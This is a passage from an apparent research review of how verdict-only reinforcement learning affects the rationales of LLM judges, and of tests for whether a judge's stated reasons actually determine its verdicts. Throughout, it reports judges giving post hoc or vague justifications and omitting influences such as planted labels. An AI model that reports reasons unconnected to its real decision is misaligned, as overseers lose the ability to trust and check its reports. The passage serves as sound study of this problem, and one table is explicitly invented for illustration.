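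A judge may also have a good reason that the reference lacks. Lai and colleagues accept this in principle but think it matters little in practice, because the strongest models all come close to the references. Another possible explanation for this closeness is that the models learned from similar data and came to favour similar reasons. References written independently by people would help separate the two explanations, although people also disagree about reasons.

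### Comparing the main points of two critiques

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues score a judge's critique by comparing it with the one that human annotators wrote. The score covers only the short critique before the verdict, not any longer thinking trace. A language model lists the core arguments in each critique, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice on their own, and counts the matches. If the human critique names a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, that error is the only human argument that counts.

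Precision is the share of the judge's core arguments that match a human one, and recall is the share of the human arguments that the judge matches. Their F1 is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

and the critique passes if F1 is above 0.5. Unlike rationale consistency, this score falls when a judge adds core arguments that the annotators didn't make, which discourages padding but can also penalise thoroughness. Suppose the human critique names one fatal error, and the judge finds it and adds two other core arguments. Recall is 1 and precision is one third, so F1 is exactly 0.5 and the critique fails, even if all three arguments are sound.

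On the 49 hand-labelled critiques mentioned earlier, the researchers also tried a simpler method, which was to show a model the request, the two answers and the critique, and ask whether the critique was accurate. The table gives the share of critiques on which each method agreed with their labels:

| Model that did the grading | Asked directly | Compared with the human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
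| GPT-5-mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 73% |

All three models did much better when they had a human critique to compare with. This makes sense because a model that grades a critique directly must find the decisive fault itself before it can tell whether the critique missed it. With a human critique, it only has to recognise the same point in different words. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5-mini for their training runs because it was cheaper than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

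The test is small, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 92% corresponds to 45 of 49 critiques, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. The labels may also have been unbalanced. When asked directly, GPT-4o-mini matched only 13 of the 49 labels, much worse than random guessing. This would happen if it approved every critique and only 13 were correct. In that case, a grader that rejected every critique would have scored 73%, as high as GPT-4o-mini scored with the human critiques.

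The choice of measure strongly affects how common bad reasons appear to be. On HelpSteer3, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique 26.1% of the time by this score, but its spurious correctness, which is Lai and colleagues' measure, was only 12.4%. Part of the difference probably arises because this score penalizes extra arguments and theirs doesn't. One comparison also used the annotators' own comments as its reference, while the other used Gemini 3 Pro's summary of them. These figures are more useful for comparing judges on the same measure than for estimating how often a judge's reasons are wrong.

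### Tests with a planted fault

Researchers who plant a fault in an answer know the right reason in advance, so they don't need written references. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) did this with technical standards for the internet. Newer standards often replace older ones, and a public index records each replacement. The researchers gave judges an answer that cited a replaced standard as current. A judge got credit only if it named that standard and objected on the grounds that it had been replaced. A judge that flagged the same citation for some other error got no credit.

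This rule alone would reward a judge that calls every old document outdated. Shah and colleagues therefore also paired the same answer with a question dated before the replacement existed, when the citation was still correct. In a pilot, one mid-sized open model objected to almost every old citation, whatever the question's date. Its stated reason was right whenever the standard had been replaced, but the model was not checking whether it had been.

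The main test gave the judges the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. On one set of 24 faulty answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 17 and the smaller Gemma 4 26B caught 13. The researchers then added a line from an incomplete record, which wrongly listed the old standard as still in force. With that line added, Gemini caught 1, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught 9 each, and Gemma caught none. The judges passed most of the missed answers without any objection, so they left no written reason to show that they had followed the record.

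The method suits faults with a definite answer, and would be hard to use for a fault such as a lack of empathy. This version covers only one kind of fault, in single answers. Even when a judge correctly says that a standard has been replaced, it can be relying on a shortcut. Some test answers cited older standards that a newer one had amended but not replaced. The judges wrongly flagged a few of these, and in every such case the two standards had nearly identical titles. A further, unplanned analysis suggests that the judges took a close resemblance between two documents as a sign that one had replaced the other.

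None of these measures shows what caused a verdict, since a judge can choose for another reason and then write the right one. In the advertisement example, o3 would score 3 out of 4 whether it preferred B because A exceeded the limit, or preferred B for its neat layout and only noticed that A exceeded the limit while looking for something to say against it.

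## What verdict-only reinforcement learning does to the reasons

To find out whether training changes a judge's reasons, researchers have to score them before and after. They also need a second copy of the judge trained the same way but with a different reward, because otherwise the change might come from the training data, the output format or the amount of training. Two teams published experiments of this kind in 2026. One reported that the reasons got worse. The other found that they got clearly worse in the larger of its two models but hardly changed in the smaller one.

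### Equal verdict rewards, diverging reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues trained judges on HelpSteer3 with GRPO, sampling eight judgments per comparison. They prompted the judges to list specific, clear reasons before the verdict and to avoid vague or repetitive ones. They trained one copy of the judge with the verdict-only reward and another, in otherwise identical training, with a reward that also depended on how well its reasons matched the human ones.

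After verdict-only training, rationale consistency (the share of the human reasons that the judge recovers) fell by about 16% on HelpSteer3, from 0.2505 to 0.2108, and by about 30% on the creative-writing comparisons, from 0.2385 to 0.1677. It rose on both sets in the other copy, so reinforcement learning as such did not cause the fall.

Throughout training, the two copies earned almost the same reward for their verdicts, but the verdict-only copy's reasons matched the human ones less and less. A developer who tracked only the verdict reward would have thought both runs equally successful.

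The HelpSteer3 lists consist mostly of faults, so praising the winner earns little credit, which probably explains part of the fall on that set. But the fall was larger on the creative-writing set, where annotators also listed each text's merits, such as a clear structure. The way the lists were built therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

Wang and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they give only one set of before-and-after figures and do not say which model it came from. They also report no repeat runs, which would show how much the scores vary between training runs. The fall of 0.04 on HelpSteer3 is modest, at about a fifth of the gap between o3 and o3-mini on the same measure.

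### From evidence to praise

The wording of the reasons changed much more than the score did. Wang and colleagues sorted the reasons into three types. An evidence-grounded reason points to something specific in an answer, such as the exact location of an error. A criterion-grounded reason names a standard but not where the answer fails it, as in "the code has a logical error." A generic or stylistic reason would fit almost any comparison, as in "Response B is more detailed."

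| Type of reason | Before training | After verdict-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-grounded | 93.6% | 45.4% |
| Criterion-grounded | 4.8% | 32.7% |
| Generic or stylistic | about 2% | 21.8% |

The share of evidence-grounded reasons fell by half, while rationale consistency fell by only a sixth. Much of the lost evidence had probably never matched the human reasons. Before training, the judge cited specific evidence in nearly every reason but found only a quarter of what the annotators had noticed.

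The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 check every reason for seven flaws:

- Style only: the reason concerns format, length or tone instead of content.
- Generic correctness: it calls one answer more correct but cites no evidence.
- Generic relevance: it calls one answer more relevant but points to nothing in it.
- One-sided praise: it praises one answer without comparing it with the other.
- Unfalsifiable: nobody could confirm or refute it from the two answers.
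- Non sequitur: its conclusion does not follow from its premises.
- Contradiction: it conflicts with another reason in the same list.

One-sided praise increased the most, from 17.76% of reasons to 61.97%. Unfalsifiable reasons and reasons that concerned only style also became much more common.

One-sided praise can still be specific and easy to check, as in "Response A stays under 100 characters." After training, 45% of the reasons cited evidence and 62% were one-sided. These shares add up to 107%, so if both analyses covered the same reasons, at least 7% of the reasons were one-sided but still cited evidence.

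One of the published examples shows that this distinction can matter a lot. A user wants a list of fighting moves for a video-game character. The annotators had three complaints about answer B: it gets the name of the setting wrong, formats its lists inconsistently and leaves out a section on the character's unique abilities. Before training, the judge found the missing section and scored one out of three. After verdict-only training, it scored zero. It praised answer A's formatting, spelling and completeness, and pointed out two language errors in B. One of its reasons, that A includes all the required sections, is close to the annotators' complaint that B lacks one, but it earned no credit.

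In another example, a user asks how to stop futurize, a tool that converts Python 2 code to Python 3, from adding certain imports. The annotators objected that the option recommended in answer A does not exist. After verdict-only training, the judge stated that A used the real option, which Wang and colleagues present as a completely incorrect analysis. But the judge had already made the same error before training. Its earlier analysis scored 0.25 because it matched a separate complaint about answer B, and training removed that good reason.

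### One model drifted and another hardly moved

Lai and colleagues ran a similar experiment, using PPO to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, other general preference data, and pairs of answers to coding and mathematics problems. They measured accuracy, spurious correctness (correct verdicts whose rationale fails) and the fidelity score (verdict and rationale both right). The table gives each percentage before and after verdict-only training.

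| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 | 39.5 → 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 | 62.4 → 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, PPE-Preference | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 34.1 → 33.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 | 44.5 → 40.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 | 70.2 → 62.5 |
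| Qwen3-14B, PPE-Preference | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 | 41.1 → 35.6 |

For Qwen3-14B, spurious correctness rose by 7 to 9 points on every benchmark. Accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points, which is too little for new correct verdicts with poor reasons to explain the increase. The fidelity score also fell by 4 to 8 points. So on many comparisons, the judge had given the right verdict for an accepted reason before training and no longer did so afterward.

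Qwen3-8B's spurious correctness, by contrast, changed by between 1 and 2 points, falling on one benchmark and rising on the other two. Sampling error alone could produce a change of 2 or 3 points on a test the size of HelpSteer3's, which has about 2,000 comparisons. On RewardBench 2, accuracy rose by 6.5 points and the fidelity score by 3.7, so many of the additional correct verdicts came with reasons that passed. Wen and colleagues' analysis of mathematics problems would lead us to expect this when good reasoning makes a correct answer more likely.

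Lai and colleagues say their results confirm that training on verdicts alone encourages superficial shortcuts, citing Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3 and Qwen3-8B on PPE-Preference. The Qwen3-14B result supports this claim, but Qwen3-8B's fidelity score fell by only 0.6 points on PPE-Preference and rose on the other two benchmarks. Their evidence shows that a verdict-only reward can make reasons worse, but not that it usually does.

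The earlier theory predicts that, in the idealised case with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, training leaves the mix of rationales behind correct verdicts unchanged. Qwen3-8B stayed close to this prediction, but Qwen3-14B departed from it, so something in its training must have favoured the weaker rationales.

It is unclear why the larger model, Qwen3-14B, drifted. Its reasons were better at the start, so they may simply have had more room to get worse. After training, the two models had similar spurious correctness on all three benchmarks, so the larger model had lost most of its advantage. Qwen3-14B may also have drifted because it could gain little accuracy from this training. Yu and colleagues found on their puzzles that answers came to depend more on the reasoning only where accuracy improved a great deal. Qwen3-8B made its one large gain in accuracy on RewardBench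 2, and its reasons did not get worse there. Both explanations are guesses, since the comparison covers only two models.

Gemini 3 Pro graded the judges both before and after training, so its bias toward reasons like its own, which complicates comparisons between companies' models, matters less here. But it also rejects vague remarks, so it would fail a judge that still found the decisive fault but had stopped naming it.

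The two experiments in which reasons clearly got worse may also have started from the same model, since the unnamed model in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* could be Qwen3-14B. If so, the results would still be a useful replication, because the teams used different algorithms, training data and measures, but they would be weaker evidence of how often this happens in other models.

The result seems to depend on more than the reward. Lai and colleagues tested three 32-billion-parameter judges that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning to predict preference labels. The judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from 73.2% to 75.1%, but their spurious correctness ranged from 32.9% to 59.0%. The judges differed in their starting models and earlier training, and Lai and colleagues give no scores from before the reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell how much of the gap it caused.

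### A narrower vocabulary

A third comparison concerns vocabulary. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues trained two judges with the same settings but different rewards. One was rewarded only for correct verdicts, and the other was also rewarded for matching human critiques. In their critiques for the HelpSteer3 validation set, the verdict-only judge used 1,633 distinct adjectives and verbs, and the other used 4,436.

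The verdict-only judge also used "provides", "comprehensive", "clear" and "engaging" more often in its critiques, while the other judge more often used "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated". This resembles the shift from specific faults to general praise in the first experiment. An exception is "lacks", a word for a fault, which was also more common in the verdict-only critiques.

The researchers conclude that judges trained only on outcomes tend to write superficial, templated feedback. But their analysis compares two trained judges without including the model before training, so it can't show whether the verdict-only judge lost vocabulary or kept roughly what it started with while the other judge gained new words from its reward. Human critiques in HelpSteer3 often name errors, so a reward for matching them would probably increase the use of words such as "incorrect".

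A count of distinct words is also a rough measure of how much a judge relies on templates. It tends to rise with the amount of text, so a judge that writes longer critiques will usually score higher. A judge could also score high by repeating one sentence pattern with different adjectives, or score low while using a small vocabulary to make a different point each time. Counting repeated phrases or sentence openings at several stages of training would be a more direct test.

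### Generic reasons and post hoc justification

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues take the rise in one-sided praise as a sign that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. In those cases, the rationale would be a post hoc justification for a verdict reached on other grounds. They also suggest that the judge stopped checking carefully because relying on easier cues earned nearly the same reward.

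The best evidence for this view comes from two results taken together. The share of reasons that cited evidence fell by half, but the reward for verdicts did not fall. If the verdicts had depended on the evidence cited in the reasons, losing so much of it should have made them worse. So after training, the verdicts probably did not depend on the kind of evidence that had disappeared.

This does not show that the reasons which remained were post hoc. Imagine three judges that each write "Response B is more detailed" and choose B:

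- One has noticed a factual error in answer A but leaves it out of its list. Its verdict has a good basis, and only its report is poor.
- Another really does choose whichever answer looks more detailed. Its reason is shallow, but the verdict depends on it, so it is not a post hoc justification.
- The last chooses B because B came second, and then writes something plausible. Only this judge gives a post hoc justification.

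If the human annotators had objected to the factual error, all three would score zero on rationale consistency. The flaw labels would not distinguish between them either, because DeepSeek-R1 would be labelling the same sentence.

A judge could realistically check the facts but report its reasons badly. Qwen3 models can write a long thinking trace before their answer, and the limit of 12,000 tokens per judgment left plenty of room for one. Rationale consistency measures only the list of reasons that follows the trace. The judge could do its checking in the trace, or in computations it never writes down, and then give a generic list without losing any reward.

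Bad reporting is probably not the full explanation. On JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, the verdict-only judges were 6 to 9 points less accurate than the copies whose reward also covered their reasons. If the judges had differed only in what they reported, their verdicts should have been equally good, so the judging itself probably differed too. The gap might still come from improvement in the other copies rather than damage to the verdict-only ones. It also doesn't show whether the verdict-only judges relied on shallow reasons or invented reasons afterwards, since either kind of judge could choose badly on hard questions.

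A reader who uses the rationale to check the verdict loses about as much in all three cases. The reader can confirm "Answer A exceeds the 100-character limit" in a few seconds, but "Answer B is clearer and more comprehensive" offers little to check, even if the judge reached its verdict carefully.

The researchers also did not test whether the judge's verdicts before training depended on the evidence it cited. If those verdicts already depended on something else, training made the judge's justifications vaguer but no more post hoc.

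## Testing whether the reasoning still determines the verdict

Researchers can't tell from reading a rationale whether the verdict depended on it, so they have to change the rationale or the answers and see whether the verdict changes too. These tests need controls because verdicts also change for unrelated reasons, such as random sampling or the order of the two answers.

No published study appears to have run these tests on a judge at successive stages of training. The existing results come from judges tested only after training and from models trained on tasks other than judging.

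### Asking for the verdict early

The simplest test is to cut the rationale short and make the judge decide. The researcher keeps, for example, the first quarter of the rationale, ends it there, and starts the verdict section for the judge to complete. Repeating this at several points shows when the verdict settles. If the judge gives the same verdict with no rationale as with the full one, the rationale probably did not change its choice.

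Yu and colleagues turn this test into a single score, the causal importance of reasoning. Let p<sub>k</sub> be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after only the first k of its T reasoning tokens, and p<sub>T</sub> the same probability after all of them. The score is

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

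Bernoulli(p) is a distribution with two outcomes, here the eventual answer with probability p and any other answer with probability 1 − p. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. In bits, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

One weakness of the score for judges is that it depends on where the decisive sentence comes in the rationale. Suppose a judge gives its eventual verdict a probability of 50% until one sentence raises it to 95%. Each cut before that sentence contributes about 0.21 bits, and each cut after it contributes nothing. The score is about 0.18 if the sentence comes nine tenths of the way through, but only 0.02 if it comes one tenth of the way through, even though the verdict depends on the sentence equally in both cases. A low score may therefore mean only that the judge found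 the decisive fault early and kept writing, so it is better to plot p<sub>k</sub> at each cut.

The other weakness comes from having only two possible verdicts. The score can approach 1 bit on a puzzle that a model has almost no chance of guessing, but a judge that starts undecided between two verdicts can't exceed 0.31 bits, even if its rationale makes it certain. Yu and colleagues deliberately favoured tasks with more than two possible answers, so a score that counts as low on their puzzles may not be low for a judge.

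An early verdict that matches the final one is also ambiguous. If a user asks for the capital of France and the answers are "Paris" and "Lyon", a good judge can choose immediately and then explain its choice correctly, but a poor judge can choose just as quickly because one answer is longer. Some matches are luck, since two unrelated choices between two answers agree half the time. The test is therefore more informative on pairs of answers that the judge can't settle without reasoning.

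The pairs that are hard for a judge may not be the ones that look hard. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges with and without an explanation before the verdict. Without the explanation, judgments generally became less consistent even on the easy set, including for many strong models. On the hard set, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. The experiment measured consistency, not accuracy, but it suggests that researchers should measure difficulty separately for each judge they test.

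Forcing a verdict can also produce an answer that doesn't reflect the judge's assessment. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied the common shortcut of reading the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first output token. Three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Across the 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the answers changed the forced verdict 89.7% of the time, because the forced reading mostly returned whichever answer came first. The verdicts in the judges' full responses changed on 47.5% of the same pairs.

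This could distort a comparison between two stages of training. If the judge learns to write more before giving its verdict, its forced early verdicts will depend more on position and disagree more often with its final ones. The rationale would then seem to have become more important, even though only the format had changed. Accuracy would not reveal the problem, because forcing an early verdict changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. A researcher can guard against this by testing both orders and reporting how often the early verdict follows position.

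### Replacing the rationale

A more direct test keeps the request and both answers but replaces the rationale with one that argues for the other answer. The judge then writes only the verdict. Where possible, the replacement should come from a sample in which the same judge chose the other answer, so that the style stays the same. The researcher also has to delete sentences such as "B is therefore better" from the replacement, because otherwise the judge can copy the conclusion.

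The control replaces the rationale with a different one for the same answer. Suppose the verdict changes on 40% of pairs when the new rationale supports the opposite answer, and on 8% when it supports the same answer. Then the direction of the argument accounts for 32 percentage points, and the other 8 come from replacing the text at all.

Even a large effect does not show that the judge originally reached its verdict by reasoning. A judge could lean towards B because of B's position, write a case for B, and then base its verdict on that case. Replacing the case would change the verdict, even though the judge wrote the original case to fit an earlier preference. Combining the two tests would expose this pattern, because the early verdict would match the final verdict, but an opposing rationale would reverse the final verdict.

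A small effect isn't always a fault either. If the replacement rationale includes the false claim that a 90-character slogan exceeds a 100-character limit, a careful judge should check the slogan and ignore the claim. It should change its verdict only for a reason that is true and important enough. The test therefore needs some replacements with true reasons that the original overlooked and some with false reasons.

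Researchers disagree about whether a judge's verdict should depend on its explanation. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, formally define an explanation as faithful if, once the evidence is fixed, it makes no difference to the judge's ranking. Yu and colleagues regard the same independence as a sign that the reasoning played no part in the verdict. The first definition guards against judges that persuasive prose can sway, but a judge that ignored its own rationale completely would also satisfy it, so it can't be used to test whether a rationale affects the verdict.

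A further version replaces the rationale with filler of the same length, such as a row of dots. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens may help it even if their content is irrelevant. To separate this effect from that of the content, the researcher compares the verdicts after the real rationale, after filler, and after no rationale. If filler leads to the same verdicts as the real rationale, the judge did not need the content. The content matters if the real rationale changes many verdicts while filler does no better than no rationale.

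Filler made of ordinary words is hard to keep neutral. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) padded scientific claims with phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known". For 67.4% of the 46 claims in a first batch, most annotators thought the padding had changed the strength of the claim. A program that screened out such phrases reduced this to 10.9% in a new batch. In a rationale, "as is well known" could make an answer seem better supported. Filler made of dots avoids this problem but looks nothing like the text a judge normally reads before its verdict, so the change of format may itself affect the verdict. Testing several kinds of filler would show whether the result depends on which one is used.

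### Editing one of the answers

The tests so far change the rationale. Another test changes a decisive fact in one of the answers and has the judge evaluate them again from scratch. If the rationale for rejecting a slogan was that it was too long, the researcher shortens the slogan to fit the limit and changes nothing else. A judge that relied on length should now change its assessment, and if the slogan had no other faults, its verdict should change too.

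The control is an edit that should make no difference, such as a change of formatting. Chen and colleagues define two rates for a judge J and an item x. Invariance S is how often the verdict stays the same after an edit T that leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and sensitivity R is how often it changes after an edit that should change it:

$$S=\Pr[J(x)=J(Tx)]\qquad R=\Pr[J(x)\neq J(Tx)]$$

The two rates are informative only together. A judge that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, and the reverse is true of one that changes its verdict after any edit.

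Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits broadened a claim, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more confident, for example by deleting "may". Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers chose the cut-off that turned it into a verdict so that they could compare judges at similar levels of invariance. Average invariance was 0.945, but average sensitivity was only 0.319.

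| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the claim to another domain | yes | 44.5% |
| Strengthen a quantifier | yes | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | yes | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a standing property | yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | no | 8.4% |
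| Change the register | no | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | no | 2.9% |

Three annotators checked whether each edit really changed the claim. They read each pair without knowing which version was edited, and a majority confirmed the intended change in 246 of 288 cases. Without this check, the judges would have been marked down for ignoring edits that did not make the intended change. Low sensitivity may still overstate how often judges miss a change, because a small edit can move a judge's score in the right direction without pushing it past the cut-off. Similarly, correcting one error in a weak answer may not make it better than the competing answer.

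These results concern verdicts on single claims, and say nothing about rationales. Sun and colleagues looked at the rationales. They made minimal edits to one answer in each of 1,000 pairs, so that an important issue changed, and recorded two rates. One was how often the rationale updated its assessment of that issue. The other was how often it repeated a claim that the edit had made false. They report both rates for judges trained with DeCert, their method of supervising reasons as well as verdicts:

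| Judge | Rationale updated | Outdated claim repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 64.5% → 88.9% | 34.0% → 11.1% |
| Qwen | 87.2% → 93.4% | 30.5% → 7.3% |

A rationale can count toward both rates. Before training, Qwen's rates add up to 117.7%, so if both cover the same pairs, at least 17.7% of its rationales updated the assessment but still repeated the outdated claim. After training, the rates add up to 100.7%, so this contradiction may have nearly disappeared.

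The test shows that the rationales had become more responsive to the answers. It doesn't show that the verdicts depended on the rationales, because the edited fact could have influenced the verdict and the rationale separately. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that the rationales reflect how the model decides.

Recording the verdict and the rationale together would reveal more. If the verdict changes but the judge repeats the old claim in its rationale, it must have used the new information in a way it did not report. If the judge correctly writes that the slogan now fits the limit but gives the same verdict, either the limit was never decisive or the judge ignored its own finding. If both change, the verdict may depend on the rationale, and replacing the rationale would help confirm this.

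### Changing a label that should not matter

A related test keeps both answers the same and changes a label attached to them. If a false label changes the verdict and the rationale does not mention the label, the rationale has left out something that influenced the verdict.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) found this behaviour in judges that had been prompted but not specially trained. They consistently favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over answers labelled as written in 1950. They also favoured answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an unspecified human, and favoured answers attributed to a language model least. On the LitBench dataset, swapping the human and language-model labels shifted verdicts by as much as 16% for GPT-4o and 22% for Gemini. The judges' explanations cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead of the labels. Those qualities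 may well have decided the other comparisons, so some of the explanations may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell which from the text alone.

Tapwal and colleagues used a similar method on judges of summaries. They showed the same two summaries with no labels, true labels, false labels, or official-looking badges that carried no information. They measured changes in the verdict and, when the verdict stayed the same, how far the explanation drifted towards a false label. When that happens, the verdict can't have depended on the part of the explanation that changed. They report substantial drift, which became markedly smaller when the judge first had to write notes with quoted evidence, could not edit them, and had to base its scores on the notes alone.

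Reasoning models, which write a long thinking trace before they answer, show the same tendency outside judging. According to Tapwal and colleagues, the 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that these models rarely mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

### Showing a second reader only the rationale

If the verdict follows from the rationale, someone who sees only the rationale should be able to work out the verdict. To test this, the researcher removes any statement of the verdict and gives the remaining text to a person or another model that has not seen the request or the answers. The reader then says which answer the text supports. Random guessing would be right half the time. Swapping the names A and B throughout the text would show whether the reader favours one letter.

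Yu and colleagues use a version of this test for puzzles, which they call the sufficiency of reasoning. They remove the answer from the reasoning, then have a second model predict the answer twice, once from the reasoning and the original question, and once from the reasoning alone. The reasoning scores 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they differ. Vague reasoning tends to fail, because a remark that the operations should be applied in order isn't enough to work out a particular matrix.

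A judge's rationale can pass this kind of test much more easily. Readers can predict the verdict from "Answer B is clearer and more comprehensive," even though that sentence would fit almost any comparison. A pass therefore shows only that the rationale argues for the verdict. A failure is more useful, because if readers conclude from the rationale that A is better but the judge chose B, the verdict did not follow from the stated reasons.

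The result can also depend heavily on how the reasoning is checked. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested whether the final answers of Search-R1, a model trained to answer questions with a search engine, followed from its last piece of reasoning. On one set of questions, a program that looked for the answer in the reasoning passed 80.8% of cases, while a model trained to recognise logical entailment passed 58.3%. The two methods agreed on about three quarters of cases.

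### Repeating the tests during training

A researcher would test whether training weakens the link between rationale and verdict by saving copies of the judge (checkpoints) at regular intervals and running the same tests on each. The tests must use the same pairs every time, and those pairs must not appear in the training data. The judge should see each pair in both orders.

The researcher should split the pairs by difficulty before training. One way is to ask the starting judge for several verdicts on each pair, without a rationale. Pairs on which it nearly always picks the labelled answer are easy, and pairs on which it does little better than chance are hard. The researcher should then draw new samples for the tests. Otherwise some pairs will look hard only because the first samples happened to include more wrong verdicts than usual, and they will seem to get easier later without any real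 change.

If each checkpoint writes its own opposing rationales and its writing has become vaguer, those rationales will be weaker, so fewer verdicts will change even if the judge relies on its rationale as much as before. Using one fixed set for all checkpoints avoids this, but the fixed set may look less and less like the judge's own writing. Running the test with both sets would show whether either problem matters. A second copy of the judge trained with a different reward would serve as a control, as in the earlier training experiments.

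The numbers below are invented to show how the results might look for 500 hard pairs at four points in training. Each "verdict changes" row gives the difference from the control in percentage points, and the other rows are percentages.

| Invented results on hard pairs | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict matches the label | 75 | 75 | 76 | 75 |
| Verdict before any rationale matches the final one | 60 | 71 | 84 | 93 |
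| Verdict changes after an opposing rationale | 55 | 41 | 22 | 9 |
| Verdict changes after filler | 31 | 22 | 11 | 4 |
| Verdict changes after a decisive fact changes | 64 | 63 | 61 | 62 |
| Second reader infers the same verdict | 94 | 95 | 95 | 96 |

In this example, accuracy stays flat while the verdict becomes much less dependent on the rationale. By step 300, the judge usually gives the same verdict before writing a rationale as after, and an opposing rationale rarely changes its verdict. The second reader would not notice this change, because the rationales still argue for the chosen answer.

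The judge still changes its verdict about as often when a decisive fact changes, so it is still reading the answers and seems to have learned to compare them without writing the comparison out. Its verdicts may be as well founded as before, even though the rationale no longer determines them. If sensitivity to decisive facts had fallen from 64 to 20 points, the judge would more likely have switched to a cue such as length or tone. The early verdicts could look the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the judge has become more efficient or shallower.

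Mixing easy and hard pairs could hide most of the change. Suppose the early verdict matches the final one on 95% of easy pairs at the start and 97% at step 300. In a test set with four easy pairs for every hard one, the overall match rate would rise only from 88% to about 96%, and much of the initial 88% would come from pairs that never needed a written rationale.

### What answer-only training did to other models

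No such series exists for judges, so the closest evidence comes from models trained on other tasks with a reward for the final answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested whether this training affects how models cite sources. The researchers compared a base model with three search agents that other teams had trained from it with reinforcement learning. Each model received a question and five passages, and had to end every sentence of its answer with a citation. The researchers then copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again.

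In one example, the base model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model then gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
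|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ reliably from the base model on any set. R-Search was higher than the base model on all four, but only its 3-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The study could probably have detected changes of about 7 points, so a large improvement is unlikely, but smaller effects are possible. This fits the earlier idealised analysis, in which training does not change behaviour that the reward doesn't depend on.

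Khan and Bhuyan also show how much a control can matter. In another version of their test, they planted the words in a passage that the model already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, the base model cited that passage every time, because the researchers had selected passages that it already cited. With them, it cited the passage somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases, so this high rate is not evidence that the planted words attracted the citations.

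The study has important limits. The agents had learned to run their own searches, but here they had to use fixed passages. They differed from the base model in both training data and the use of reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. The altered passage also contains words from the answer, and some of the moved citations may reflect an attempt to follow the instruction to use only the passages.

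*Beyond Correctness* examined some of the same agents while they ran their own searches. A language model graded whether their reasoning properly used what they had just retrieved. On one set of questions, two versions of Search-R1 answered 48.0% and 48.8% correctly, but their reasoning passed this check 68.5% and 24.1% of the time. As with judges, the reasoning differed far more than the accuracy. The check graded the text without changing it, so it doesn't show which steps affected the answers.

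Of these studies, only the one by Yu and colleagues tracked the effect of the reasoning on the answer during training. Causal importance fell on 19 of 40 puzzle types, and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 types. Puzzles with larger gains in accuracy tended to have larger gains in sufficiency, with a correlation of 0.57, but the correlation with causal importance was only 0.17 and could easily be due to chance. Reasoning can therefore become easier for others to follow without becoming more important to the model's own answer.

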